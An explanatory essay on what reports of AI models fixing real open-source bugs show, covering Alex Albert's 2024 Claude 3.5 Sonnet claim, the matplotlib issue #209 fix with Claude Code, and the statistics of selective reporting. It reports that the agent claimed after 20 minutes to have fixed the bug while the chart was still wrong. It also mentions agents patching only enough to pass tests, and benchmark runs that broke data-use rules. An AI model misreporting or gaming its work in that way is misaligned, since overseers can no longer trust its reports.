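# Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reports of AI fixing real bugs in open-source software: what they show about capability

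## The June 2024 report about Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and code to continue the text a user gives it. The AI company Anthropic released it on 20 June 2024. The same day, Alex Albert, who led Anthropic's developer relations team, wrote in a thread on X that the model had fixed a bug in an open-source library that an Anthropic engineer was using. He also wrote that it had changed the "timelines" of some of the best engineers he knew, meaning their estimates of when AI will reach some level, often human-level ability.

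A report like this is an anecdote, meaning one or a few cases that the person reporting chose to tell. Many more have appeared since, some of them far better documented. Researchers have also scored models on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule), counted the AI-written changes that real projects accept, and asked engineers how much time the tools save them. Albert's thread mixes several of these kinds of evidence in a few short messages, so a reader needs some vocabulary to distinguish them.

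### How people fix bugs in open-source software

A library is code that other programs can reuse. A programmer who needs to handle dates or draw charts usually uses a library instead of writing that part from scratch. A library is open-source if anyone may read its code, change it and propose changes to it. The code is kept in a repository, a collection of files with a record of every past change, and one or more maintainers decide what goes into it.

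Suppose a date library gives the wrong weekday for 29 February. A user who notices can open an issue, a public entry on the project's page that describes the bug and preferably shows how to reproduce it. The user or someone else then finds the cause and writes a patch, which specifies the exact lines to remove and add. A careful contributor also writes a test, a few lines of code that check which weekday the library gives for 29 February. The test should fail on the old code and pass on the new. The contributor also runs the project's existing tests, because fixing one function can easily break another.

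The contributor then opens a pull request (PR), which proposes the change to the project. A maintainer reviews it and may want a different approach or spot a case the contributor missed. If satisfied, the maintainer merges the pull request into the project's main code, and other users get the fix when they update.

An engineer in a hurry can skip most of this. Because the code is open, they can patch their local copy and keep working, and the maintainers may never learn of the fix.

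### Models, agents and scaffolds

A language model takes in text and puts out text, so a programmer using one through a chat window has to find the right file, paste in the faulty function, read the model's suggestion, copy it back and run the tests.

An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. The model outputs a request, such as to open a file or run the tests. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text, and the model uses it to choose its next request. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or when it reaches a limit on steps or cost. The scaffold is everything around the model that makes this possible: the prompts, tools and control code.

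Anthropic wrote in a later post on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software tasks, that an agent's performance can vary significantly with the scaffold even when the underlying model stays the same. To say that a model fixed a bug can therefore mean that a person did most of the work in a chat window, or that an agent went from a description of the bug to a finished patch without help.

### What Albert claimed

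Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post from 24 June 2024 by a writer who follows AI developments closely, reproduces the thread four days after the release. Albert makes five claims in the thread, and they do not all have the same kind of support.

Albert quotes what he presents as the real words of an Anthropic engineer, and says they came after the model had fixed a bug in an open-source library. He describes the bug fix in half a sentence and gives no further details.

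He uses that quotation to support a much larger claim, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the first model he had seen change the timelines of some of the best engineers he knew. Albert does not say how many engineers he meant, what they had believed before or how far their views moved. The context makes it fairly clear that they came to expect powerful AI sooner, but less clear what they were forecasting. A gloss in Mowshowitz's post defines "timelines" as the number of years until human-level AI, but an engineer impressed by a bug fix might as easily have been thinking about when models would take over programming.

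The thread also reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 64% of the cases in an internal test made from real pull requests to open-source projects, while Claude 3 Opus passed 38%. Opus had been Anthropic's most capable model until then, and the new one ran at twice the speed for a fifth of the price. The test result is the only one of the five claims with documentation behind it. Anthropic's release announcement gives both figures, and the *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, a technical document that accompanied the release, describes the test at more length. Albert added his own impression that on some cases the model found the bug, fixed it and then spent the rest of its output updating documentation and code comments, so that it "almost felt like it was playing with us". He meant this as praise, but did not say whether anyone had asked for the extra edits.

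Albert also wrote that everyone at Anthropic, from people with no coding experience to senior software engineers, was using Claude to write code that saved them hours. He did not say over what period they saved those hours, or indicate that anyone had measured the saving. He wrote "Claude" rather than "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", so some of the benefit may have come from earlier models.

Albert's last claim is a forecast that language models would be writing "a large percentage of code" within a year. He named no figure and did not say whose code he meant, so the forecast is hard to score. AI World (2026) found that AI agents co-authored only 2% of pull requests across a million open-source repositories in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026, while MTS Live's *6/4*, a newsletter issue of June 2026, put Claude's share of new code at Anthropic at 80%.

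Two versions of the model share the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024), the company released an upgrade under the same name on 22 October 2024. Albert was writing about the June version, so results for the October version are little evidence about the model his colleague had used.

### What is missing from the account

Albert posted the engineer's words as an image, and its text is hard to recover. Mowshowitz's copy of the thread goes straight from Albert's introduction of the quotation to his next message. AI News' *Claude Crushes Code* (2024), a newsletter issue of 21 June that also covered the thread, has only empty placeholders for its pictures. Its one-line summary says that Albert quoted an engineer "saying it fixed a bug in an open source library". But according to the newsletter, Claude 3 Opus wrote the summaries of posts on X, and this one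 follows Albert's caption so closely that it may be based on the caption alone. No transcription seems to be in circulation, so readers of these copies know only that an engineer said something striking after the fix.

Albert also leaves out the details of the fix. He does not name the library, so nobody outside the company can look for the issue or the pull request, if there ever was one. He does not describe the bug, which might have been a mistyped character or a fault that ran through a dozen files. He does not show the patch, so other programmers cannot check whether it removed the cause or only hid the symptom. He does not give the prompts either, so readers cannot tell how much of the work an engineer did. The engineer might have already found the faulty function and pasted it into a chat window, which would be much of the job, or might have only given an agent an error message.

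Albert also does not say how many attempts the fix took, how many other bugs the engineer had tried on the model without success, or whether the library's maintainers accepted the fix or even saw it.

These omissions don't suggest that Albert made the story up. Posts on X are short, and a company may have ordinary reasons not to publish its engineers' working sessions. The claim that a good model could fix a bug in a library was also quite believable by mid-2024. By Anthropic's own figures, the older Opus already passed more than a third of a test consisting of such tasks. The omissions matter because Albert and some of his readers later relied heavily on the case.

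### How people reacted in June 2024

VentureBeat, a technology news site, covered the thread on the day of the release and called Albert "obviously biased". His job was to interest outside programmers in Anthropic's products. It also quoted another Anthropic employee, Maggie Vo, who said the model could now do "half my job". The article also reported failures that users had posted within hours. The model struggled at tic-tac-toe, and when the journalist Timothy B. Lee asked whether 100 pennies or three quarters were worth more, it first chose the quarters.

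People with no stake in Anthropic were also impressed. On the morning of the release, the software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that it was probably now the best language model available. He was judging the model as a whole, so his opinion adds nothing about the engineer's bug.

Most of the argument that Mowshowitz collected was about what Albert's thread meant for the future. Andrea Miotti, who runs a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, wrote that this was what recursive self-improvement looks like in practice. The phrase refers to a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build even better AI. Dean Ball, a writer on technology policy, answered that this was what it looks like when people use powerful tools to do their work, and mocked the idea that higher productivity should frighten anyone.

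Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, objected to the term. He argued that it had once meant a system able to improve itself without human help, but that people had stretched it to cover any AI system useful for building later ones. Another user agreed, and pointed out that a model capable of self-improvement in the original, dangerous sense would have reached the next level on Anthropic's own risk scale. Anthropic had placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at level 2, which means no risk of catastrophic harm. Anthropic said that its checks for autonomous ability used coding tasks similar to the internal pull-request test, and that the model stayed below the thresholds for concern. The tests and thresholds were the company's own, but the results count against Miotti's reading if the term is taken in its older sense. Levin's distinction was still in use in 2026, when Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*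 referred to "full" recursive self-improvement in discussing systems that could build their own successors.

Mowshowitz took a position between Miotti's and Ball's. He thought the thread was plainly no sign of a runaway process, "not yet", but wrote that if the new model had substantially sped up engineering inside Anthropic, that was how such a process would begin. The only support in the thread for such a speedup is Albert's remark about hours saved, which is the vaguest of his statements about the present.

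Miotti, Ball and Levin disagreed about how to describe the event, but all of them accepted Albert's account of it. In the exchanges Mowshowitz reproduced, nobody asks which library it was.

Mowshowitz did discuss selection, but in defence of the model. Critics were sharing puzzles that a six-year-old could solve and Claude could not. He replied that they had chosen those puzzles because language models were known to fail on them, so the failures were weak evidence of the model's general ability. His reply is fair, and it applies equally to a success that an employee picked out for launch day.

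### The questions the report raises

Did the model's patch only get the engineer's program running again, or would the library's maintainers have accepted it? How many bugs would the model have fixed if the engineer had brought it twenty like this one? Does its 64% score on the company's internal test help answer that, or does the test leave out something that matters in a real project?

Engineers who say that a tool saves them hours may or may not be right, and it is unclear whether they can tell. If Albert described his engineers correctly, they changed their minds about the future of AI after seeing something at work that outsiders have not seen. How much should that sway a stranger who knows only that they changed their minds? What would Albert have had to publish alongside the quotation for the stranger to judge the case directly?

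## What it means to say that a model fixed a bug

Programmers use "fixed" loosely. It can mean that an error message has stopped appearing on one laptop, or that a corrected library has run on thousands of machines for a year without trouble. "The model fixed it" is even less precise, because it also doesn't specify how much of the work a person did.

Such claims are easier to compare on two scales. The first is the depth of the fix, or how close it came to a lasting repair. The second is the division of work, or which parts the model did and which a person did.

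### The depth of a fix

The date library that gives the wrong weekday for 29 February might have a faulty rule for leap years, which would also make every later date in a leap year wrong by one day.

The shallowest fix removes only the symptom. For example, a patch could add a special case that corrects the answer for 29 February. That would satisfy the user who complained, but the answer for 1 March would still be wrong. A deeper patch repairs the leap-year rule that caused the error, which also corrects the March dates.

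Whether passing the tests is a stricter standard depends on what the tests check. If the only relevant test checks 29 February, both patches pass. Maintainers turn down some patches that pass every test, since they can also consider whether a patch repairs the cause of the bug, fits the way the rest of the library works, and will still be understandable in five years.

Even a merged fix may fail in use. For example, a rule that makes every fourth year a leap year looks right, and a busy maintainer might well accept it. But 2100 is not a leap year, so the rule gives wrong dates after February 2100. A program that calculates when a 99-year lease ends will hit the error long before then.

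A fix does not have to reach these points in order. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), Miguel de Icaza describes offering a small bug fix to the open-source game engine Godot. His team had already used the fix in its own copy of the engine. He disclosed that he had worked with AI, which broke the project's strict rules on AI contributions, and Godot rejected the patch. If his account is right, the fix worked in practice but was not merged. It is therefore better to list which points a fix reached than to give it a single grade.

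### The division of work

Fixing a bug involves at least six tasks. Someone has to choose the bug, diagnose the cause, write the patch, notice when an attempt has failed, clean up the code and vouch for the result.

People who say that a model fixed a bug often mean only that it wrote the code change, because that is the part they saw. Other tasks, such as finding the cause, can take more skill. An engineer correcting a faulty leap-year rule may change only one line after spending most of the effort finding it.

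Noticing failed attempts is easy to overlook because a finished patch doesn't show them, but it matters a great deal for judging a model's ability. If a model produces five patches and only the last one works, a person who can recognise the working patch gets a fix, but someone who can't may accept the first one.

Vouching for a change means publicly taking responsibility for it. A contributor who opens a pull request is telling the maintainers that the change is worth their time, and a maintainer who merges it is telling users that they can rely on it. De Icaza writes that the people who depend on his library trust him to decide what goes in, and that he has the same responsibility when a patch came from a prompt.

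### Matplotlib issue #209

One case from 2026 is described in enough detail to place on both scales. Matplotlib is a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. For 15 years its open issues included number 209, a complaint that 3D scatter plots did not work with logarithmic axes. On a logarithmic axis, the values 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally spaced, which helps with data that ranges from very small to very large.

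Matplotlib's older reference page for *Axes3D.set_xscale* carried a warning that any non-linear scale on 3D axes would "yield nonsensical results". In June 2020 a student asked on the project's mailing list how to get a logarithmic scale in 3D. Thomas Caswell replied that this was a very long-standing limitation and linked to issue #209 (*Logarithmic scale in 3D surface*, 2020).

The bug is awkward because the order of operations matters. To draw a 3D point on a flat screen, the library combines the point's coordinates into a position. Suppose a simplified version in which the horizontal position is 0.8x + 0.6y, and a point has x = 100 and y = 10. With logarithmic axes, the library should take the logarithms first, which gives 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. If it combines the coordinates first and then takes the logarithm, it gets log 86, or about 1.93. The program doesn't crash, but the point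 lands in the wrong place and the user gets a misleading chart.

In *Fifteen Years in Fifty Minutes*, Scott Shambaugh (2026) describes how the bug was fixed. He had worked on the 3D part of matplotlib for years and become one of its maintainers. He had once spent a full day on issue #209 and made little progress. He knew that the library had to apply the scales between reading the data and projecting it, but it might have to do so in dozens of places across some twenty thousand lines of code. He also expected few signs of progress until nearly all of it was right. He thought the job would take him days more, perhaps a week, and put it aside for years.

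On 16 January 2026 Shambaugh gave the problem to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Claude Opus 4.5. He told it what he knew and what had to happen, had it make a plan, and left it to work. After 20 minutes the agent reported that it had fixed the issue, but the chart was still wrong. He replied that the rendering was "messed up" and that transformations were still missing somewhere. Ten minutes later the chart was wrong again, though he could see some progress. It came out right after four or five such rounds, which took about 50 minutes in all.

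The working version changed the code in about a dozen places. One was far from the 3D code, in a part of the library that Shambaugh knew less well. That part automatically applied a transformation meant for 2D charts whenever a user set an axis to logarithmic. Unless the patch overrode it, the library would stretch the data twice, and in the wrong direction. Shambaugh writes that this would have taken him "ages to discover".

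He then spent a few hours debugging, tidying and restructuring the code, partly by hand and partly with narrow prompts, before he thought it was good enough for a pull request.

### Where issue #209 falls on the scales

According to *What's new in Matplotlib 3.11.0* (2026), version 3.11.0 was released on 11 June 2026 and added support for logarithmic and other non-linear scales on 3D axes. Matplotlib's release note on the change, *Non-linear scales on 3D axes*, describes it as resolving a long-standing issue. The current reference page for *Axes3D.set_zscale* lists "log" among the accepted values and no longer has the old warning.

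The patch fixed the cause of the bug. The charts come out right, the patch dealt with the conflicting 2D code, and the project shipped the result. A workaround, such as taking the logarithms of the data before plotting it and relabeling the axes by hand, would have left the library broken. The merge is a somewhat weaker outside check than it would be for a stranger's patch, because Shambaugh is a maintainer himself.

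It is harder to say how well the fix has held up. Matplotlib's announcement of version 3.11.1, a bugfix release from July 2026, lists three repairs to 3D plots, which concern clipped axis labels, inverted axes and restoring an aspect setting. None of the descriptions mentions logarithmic scales. This is only weak evidence that the fix works, since a lack of bug reports could also mean that few people have tried the new feature.

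After 20 minutes, the fix had reached none of these points, despite the agent's report. After 50 minutes, the symptom was gone and the cause was probably repaired, but the code was not yet fit to submit. The title of Shambaugh's post therefore refers to the time it took to get a working chart. The mergeable fix took several hours, on top of the day he had spent earlier.

The release documents do not mention AI, so the only source for the division of work is Shambaugh's account. It seems fairly trustworthy, since he includes the failed rounds and the hours of cleanup, which make the story less impressive. He divides the tasks as follows.

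| Task | Who did it in issue #209 |
|---|---|
| Choosing the bug | Shambaugh |
| Diagnosing the cause | Shambaugh supplied the general approach; Claude Code worked out where the changes belonged |
| Writing the patch | Claude Code, with later changes by Shambaugh |
| Noticing failed attempts | Shambaugh |
| Cleaning up | Shambaugh, partly with Claude Code |
| Vouching for the result | Shambaugh |

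Noticing the failures was a larger contribution than the length of the two messages suggests. Matplotlib's testing tools can compare a new chart with a stored image of the correct one, but this feature had never worked, so it could not have produced a correct image to store. Someone had to look at the chart and know what it should look like. Shambaugh remarks that the model was not yet as good at seeing as it was at reasoning.

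### The model, the agent and the assisted expert

Issue #209 shows different things about ability depending on whether we ask what the model can do alone, what it can do as an agent inside a scaffold, or what an expert can do with the agent's help.

Without tools, Opus 4.5 might have proposed a sensible patch for issue #209 if given the right files and a description of the problem, but it could not have run the code. Shambaugh never used the model that way, so his story provides no evidence of whether it could have written such a patch.

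The agent's own result was the version it delivered after 20 minutes, which was wrong. It had some help even with that version, because an expert had written the instructions. This was only one attempt, and a different prompt might have led the agent to keep checking its work. Still, the attempt should count as a failure in any assessment of whether an agent could have closed issue #209 by itself in January 2026.

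Working together, the expert Shambaugh and the agent had a working chart within the hour, after Shambaugh had failed alone and the agent had failed without further help.

All three abilities can change independently. Anthropic noted that a new scaffold can change an agent's results even with the same model, and a new model can change them within the same scaffold. Shambaugh had used Claude Code with earlier models and found that it needed step-by-step prompting and was as likely to wreck a project as to help when left to run freely. He writes that Opus 4.5 was the first model reliable enough to leave alone with a problem. Anthropic was also updating Claude Code, so the model may not explain the whole difference.

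People also get better at working with agents. Ben Balter started a WordPress plugin in 2011 and had nearly stopped maintaining it by 2023. In *AI made open source fun again*, Balter (2026) writes that agents revived the project and that four failed attempts taught him how to work with one. He introduces that lesson with a rewrite of old code that nobody wanted to do, so the failures are probably better evidence about long chores than about bug fixes. Even so, they show that a maintainer's first few tries with an agent can be a poor guide to what the two can do together later.

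Balter's case also shows how little a count of AI-written code can reveal about the division of work. By 7 November 2026 the plugin had received 756 commits (recorded changes to the code) that year. He attributes 478 of them to agents, counting every commit from his own account since May 2025 as AI work. He typed none of that code, but he read every change before accepting it, and he advises other maintainers to keep the decisions for themselves. The count doesn't show who diagnosed the problems or how many proposed changes he sent back.

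De Icaza's experience with SwiftTerm is an example of the person doing very little. He used to check other people's copies of his library for changes, and in one copy someone had apparently set an agent to fix every open issue in quick succession. He judged that none of the patches was worth merging, because they removed symptoms and left the deeper faults in place. Other early AI patches had the same weakness, and he would sometimes write a proper fix himself after seeing one.

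De Icaza writes that AI patches have gone from flatly wrong to roughly right over the past year. He estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he now receives involve AI in some way. Many agents still do only what is needed to pass a test, without accounting for the rest of the library, so the first version often needs more work. Sometimes the contributor does that work, and sometimes de Icaza does it himself and merges the patch.

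Better models probably explain most of this improvement, given how wrong the early patches were, but the contributors changed too. The person who ran an agent on all the issues never submitted anything. The people who send pull requests now have usually run into the bug in their own work, and many have tested the fix there. De Icaza's account doesn't show how much each change contributed.

De Icaza also runs automated reviews with models from Anthropic and OpenAI before he reads a contributor's patch line by line. Anthropic's version starts several agents at once, each looking for different kinds of mistakes. He says the reviews find design flaws and rare side effects that would take him hours to trace. By November he was relying on software for much of the work of noticing failed attempts, which Shambaugh had to do himself in January, though de Icaza still made the final decision.

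### How much credit the model deserves

There is a good case for giving the model more credit for fixing issue #209 than a tool would get, though one could argue that Shambaugh fixed it himself with Claude Code as his tool. He steered the agent and did most of the six tasks.

Before he started the agent, Shambaugh had years of experience with the code, had spent a day on this bug and had the right general idea, but he still had no working chart. His feedback during the 50 minutes gave little detail, and in the remarks he quotes, he named no file or function. He could not have steered the agent towards the conflicting 2D transformation, because he did not know about it. Human programmers routinely get similar help from managers who assign the bug, testers who report that the page still looks wrong and reviewers who ask for tidier code, and people still say that the programmer fixed it.

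But the comparison with a human programmer also counts against the model. Colleagues would soon stop trusting a programmer who said a chart was finished when anyone who opened it could see that it was wrong. Shambaugh's feedback was brief, but by writing that transformations were still missing, he told the agent what kind of mistake to look for. A user who knew less might only have said that the chart looked odd. Shambaugh's opening instructions had also ruled out many wrong approaches.

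How much this help matters depends on how visible the failures are. A badly distorted chart is easy to spot, but if the bug had been a rounding error in a payments library, the first wrong patch might have looked correct, and a less careful user would have accepted it.

An issue can stay open for 15 years because it is hard, because nobody has time to fix it, or both, so the bug's age is weaker evidence of the model's capability than the headline suggests. Shambaugh writes that everyone who tried to fix issue #209 had failed, so it was clearly difficult. But he also thought he could solve it with about another week of full-time work, and volunteers rarely have a spare week. De Icaza recalls that he used to fix bugs when his children went to sleep early.

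It seems fair to credit the model with searching through the code and writing most of the patch, which were the parts that had stopped Shambaugh. The case gives no evidence that the model could detect when the fix was complete.

The credit can't be divided exactly any further, because the fix needed both the agent and the expert. Whether the agent could have fixed the bug alone is easier to settle, at least in principle. Someone could give the same agent the old version of matplotlib and the issue text, without the expert's help, and see how often it produces a correct chart.

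### Whether the case shows general intelligence

Shambaugh goes much further and concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived. The term usually means AI that can match humans across most kinds of intellectual work. He writes that AI took less than an hour to solve a problem he couldn't easily solve, in a field where he was plausibly the world's leading expert.

The case supports part of this. Nobody had published a working fix, so the agent was not repeating a known answer. It had to connect two distant parts of a large library, one of which a maintainer with years of experience did not understand well. Most people would call a programmer intelligent for doing that.

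The agent's advantage over the world's leading expert lay largely outside that expert's speciality. Shambaugh was the expert on 3D plotting, but he says the problem also required expertise in scale transformations, which he lacked. The agent's breadth is valuable, and breadth may be where models help specialists most, but it is different from beating a specialist at their own speciality.

It is harder to argue that the model is "general" than that it is "intelligent", because one bug in one library can't show that a system works well across many fields, however difficult the bug was. Shambaugh seems aware of this, since he also points to similar experiences among developers elsewhere and to progress outside programming, and calls his own story "a snapshot in time". His conclusion therefore depends mostly on that wider evidence, and it could be right even though issue #209 does little to establish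 it.

Shambaugh also grants that models still needed steering and careful fact-checking when he wrote the post in June 2026. Whether such a system counts as AGI depends partly on whether AGI must be able to work without an expert nearby. Shambaugh doesn't require that. Someone who does would say that the system in his story was Shambaugh and the model together, and that he supplied some of its intelligence.

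### Where the June 2024 report falls

Albert's report about Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows very little on either scale. On depth, it implies that at least one engineer at Anthropic thought the symptom was gone, but it doesn't show whether the fix went any deeper.

The engineer was using the library and so probably ran into the bug and chose to have it fixed. Claude presumably wrote at least most of the patch, since Albert would otherwise have had no reason to credit it. We can't tell from his wording how they divided the other tasks.

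Issue #209 shows how much a true statement of this kind can leave out. Someone could fairly have announced in January 2026 that Claude had fixed a 15-year-old bug in an open-source library, without mentioning a day of earlier work, several failed attempts and hours of cleanup. Albert's statement could also be true and leave out as much.

There are some reasons to guess that the engineer did much of the work. Shambaugh found that models before Opus 4.5 needed close guidance, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out well over a year earlier. De Icaza's early AI patches mostly hid symptoms. But neither was describing this model on this bug, and Albert had probably picked an unusually good case. The engineer's reaction also suggests that the model contributed more, since an experienced programmer would be unlikely to rethink the future of AI because a model had typed out a correction they already had in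 mind.

Albert described the model finding bugs as well as fixing them, but he was talking about cases in Anthropic's internal test. Nothing in the thread shows that this description also applies to the engineer's bug. The difference matters for the claim about timelines, because a model that can find the cause of an unfamiliar fault and detect when its own patch has failed is much closer to replacing an engineer than one that needs an engineer to do both.

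## What one success says about how often a model succeeds

If Albert had published the missing details and they showed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet found and fixed the cause of the bug without help, the case would have been an existence proof, meaning it showed that something can happen at least once. Readers would still not have known the model's success rate, which is the share of attempts at a specified kind of task that succeed under specified conditions.

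A single success disproves the claim that a language model could never fix such a bug. It is much less useful to an engineer deciding whether to give the model the next bug, or to someone forecasting when models will take over programming, because both need to know how often the model succeeds.

A reader who concludes from one fixed bug that a model can fix similar bugs is assuming that the fix was real, that the model did not get it by luck or by recalling a published answer, that the bug is typical of some stated kind, and that the case would have been reported even if the model had failed.

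### Bad patches and lucky runs

Many AI-written patches look right but are wrong. *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) is an interview with a co-author of a study on how often AI-written patches for security vulnerabilities succeed, and its title suggests the answer. But a general failure rate is mainly a reason to check a patch. Once a competent person has checked this one, the rate for other patches hardly matters. If the patch is public, this premise is the easiest of the four to settle.

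Luck is harder to rule out, because the same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) gave the same agents the same bugs ten times. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and small early differences grew into different approaches to the problem. This happened even at the setting meant to make a model's output repeatable.

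In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. They described a single run as a random draw. When they compared combinations on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

Running the agent again on the same bug usually costs little and can help show whether the first fix was luck. Even a lucky fix shows that the model has some ability, because a program that produced random characters would never fix a leap-year rule.

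In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on how the agent could use the data, and the seven highest-scoring runs were among them. Reporting only the best result can therefore mean reporting a flawed one.

### Recall

Running the agent again does not rule out recall, because a model that has memorised a fix will probably produce it every time. If someone fixed the bug in public before the training data ended, the model may have seen the patch. This could be true in Albert's case even if the engineer had never heard of a fix. Programs often use old versions of libraries, so the maintainers might have released a fix months earlier that the engineer's copy lacked.

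An open issue suggests that no fix is public yet, but doesn't guarantee it, because public copies of a library can contain unsubmitted fixes, like those de Icaza found.

Mathematicians have run into the same problem. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which an AI system screened 700 conjectures that a database listed as open, and human experts judged the results. They counted 13 conjectures as addressed, but eight of those already had solutions in the literature, and only five solutions seemed to be new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the system solved four by itself.

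One could object that recall is part of any programmer's skill. An engineer who has seen the same leap-year mistake in another library will fix this one faster, and nobody calls that cheating. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, make a similar distinction for mathematics, following the mathematician Terence Tao. At one end, a model reproduces a solution from its training data. Towards the other end, it combines known techniques in a new way, which can be legitimate research. For predicting success on new bugs, only the first kind is a serious problem, since a memorised patch is useless for a bug that nobody has fixed yet. (Benchmarks made from old bugs have this problem on a larger scale.)

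### Whether the bug is typical

"A bug in an open-source library" could be a mistyped character or a fault that appears once a month on one kind of processor. Fixing one is weak evidence that a model can fix the other.

A model that has fixed a hard bug may still fail to fix one that people would find easier. People who can fix hard bugs can usually fix easier ones, but the tasks that are hard for models are not always the ones that are hard for people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, could write good code and still make mistakes with pennies and quarters.

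Mathematics shows more clearly how much the choice of problems matters. By the summer of 2026, AI had solved a number of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs the website that collects them, considers many of the solved problems obscure and says their solutions needed only simple changes to well-known methods. So he and Adamczewski fixed in advance a list of 68 open Erdős problems, which Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty. They gave five AI models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four solved none.

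That score probably understates the models' mathematical ability, because they had to write each proof in a form that a computer could check. Still, nobody could have predicted 3% from the list of announced successes. The remedy is to say in advance which kind of problem a claim covers, and then test the model on several problems of that kind. "Claude can fix date errors in small Python libraries" is a less exciting claim than "Claude can fix bugs", but twenty attempts would test it fairly well.

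### What selection does to the evidence

Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's complaint about AI in mathematics that "Successes are announced and failures are not." They call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". The denominator is the total number of attempts, including failures. *Bolzano* (2026) reports both, with a few hundred solutions from 3,800 automated attempts at open problems. Four of the confirmed solutions answered questions from papers at a leading computer science conference, and someone who heard only about those four would have a much higher opinion of the system.

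One success rules out very little about a model's success rate, even when the test is fair. Suppose an engineer names one bug in advance, lets the model try once, and would have reported a failure just as readily. If the model succeeds, the usual 95% lower bound on its success rate is the rate at which it would have had only a 5% chance of doing so. For a single attempt, that rate is 5%. Ten successes in ten attempts would raise the bound to 74%.

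Now suppose that many people try, and we hear only that someone succeeded. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a poor model with p = 2% and N = 200, that chance is 98.2%, so someone will almost certainly have a success to post about.

Before reading such a post, a reader might think there is a 20% chance that the model is a strong one that fixes 50% of bugs, and an 80% chance that it is this weak one, which fixes 2%. In the fair test, the strong model is 25 times as likely to succeed as the weak one, a number statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the reader's starting odds of 1 to 4 by 25 gives odds of 25 to 4, or a probability of about 86% that the model is the strong one.

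A reader who hears only that at least one of 200 people succeeded should stay at about 20%. This would happen almost 100% of the time with the strong model and 98.2% of the time with the weak one, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.02.

| Attempts behind the one reported success | Chance that the weak model (2%) produces one | Likelihood ratio for the strong model (50%) | Reader's 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
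| 1 | 2% | 25 | 86% |
| 10 | 18% | 5.5 | 58% |
| 50 | 64% | 1.6 | 28% |
| 200 | 98% | 1.02 | 20% |

The drop is steep. Ten quiet attempts, which one engineer could make in a week, are enough to remove most of the evidence.

Readers usually don't know which row of the table applies. Someone who thinks it equally likely that the engineer named the bug in advance and that Albert picked the best of 200 attempts should raise their estimate from 20% to about 27%. The 200 attempts seem closer to the truth here, because if Claude was as widely used inside Anthropic as Albert said, he had a great many attempts to choose from.

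Albert's anecdote is weak evidence about Claude 3.5 Sonnet for another reason. By June 2024 a model that succeeded only 2% of the time was no longer a realistic alternative, since the older Opus had passed 38% of Anthropic's internal test. The open question was whether the new model's success rate was closer to 38% or to the announced 64%. Even fixing a bug named in advance would favour the higher figure by only 1.7 to 1, so the anecdote could hardly distinguish between them, however honestly Albert had chosen it.

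### When attempts are not independent or equally hard

The table assumes that attempts are independent and that every bug is equally hard for the model. Neither assumption is true, and the effect of these errors depends on whether people try different bugs or the same one.

Suppose the weak model has a 20% chance on 20 of the 200 bugs and no chance on the rest, so its average is still 2%. If 200 engineers each try a different bug, the chance of at least one success is 98.8%, slightly higher than before, so news of a success is still almost worthless as evidence of how often the model succeeds.

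If all 200 attempts are at one bug drawn at random from the list, the weak model will succeed at least once only about 10% of the time, because it can't fix the other nine bugs in ten however often it tries. Suppose the strong model always fixes half of all bugs and never fixes the other half, so its chance is 50%. A success then favours the strong model 5 to 1, which raises the reader's probability that the model is strong from 20% to 56%. A success among many attempts at one bug named in advance is therefore better evidence than a success among many attempts at whatever bugs people happened to have.

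Real agents behave somewhat like this. Bjarnason and his colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, which uses automated tests to score attempts at 500 real bug reports and change requests. Two of their agents produced the results below. The figures in brackets show what the results would have been if every task were equally difficult and every attempt were independent.

| Agent's model | Solved on an average try | Solved at least once in five tries | Solved in all five tries |
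|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% (88%) | 15.5% (0.5%) |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% (99%) | 49.1% (10%) |

Both agents solved far fewer tasks at least once, and far more tasks every time, than the simple formula predicts. They were very likely to solve some tasks and very unlikely to solve others. After an agent has failed to fix a bug four times, its fifth try is therefore less likely to succeed than its average success rate suggests. Similarly, a bug that the agent has fixed once is more likely than average to be one that it can fix again.

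### When one case is strong evidence

Doctors have long thought about single cases. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007) asked in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* when a treatment's effect is dramatic enough to believe without a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment.

Glasziou and his colleagues give the example of a child with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. A nurse suggested the "mother's kiss", in which the mother blocks the child's other nostril and blows into the child's mouth. The bead came out within ten seconds. If it had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed in place for 720 periods of ten seconds. The researchers divide the rate of success during treatment by the rate before it. Since there were no earlier successes, they count half of one to avoid dividing by zero, and get 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 720) = 1,440. The chance that the bead would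 have come out in those ten seconds anyway is about 1 in 720.

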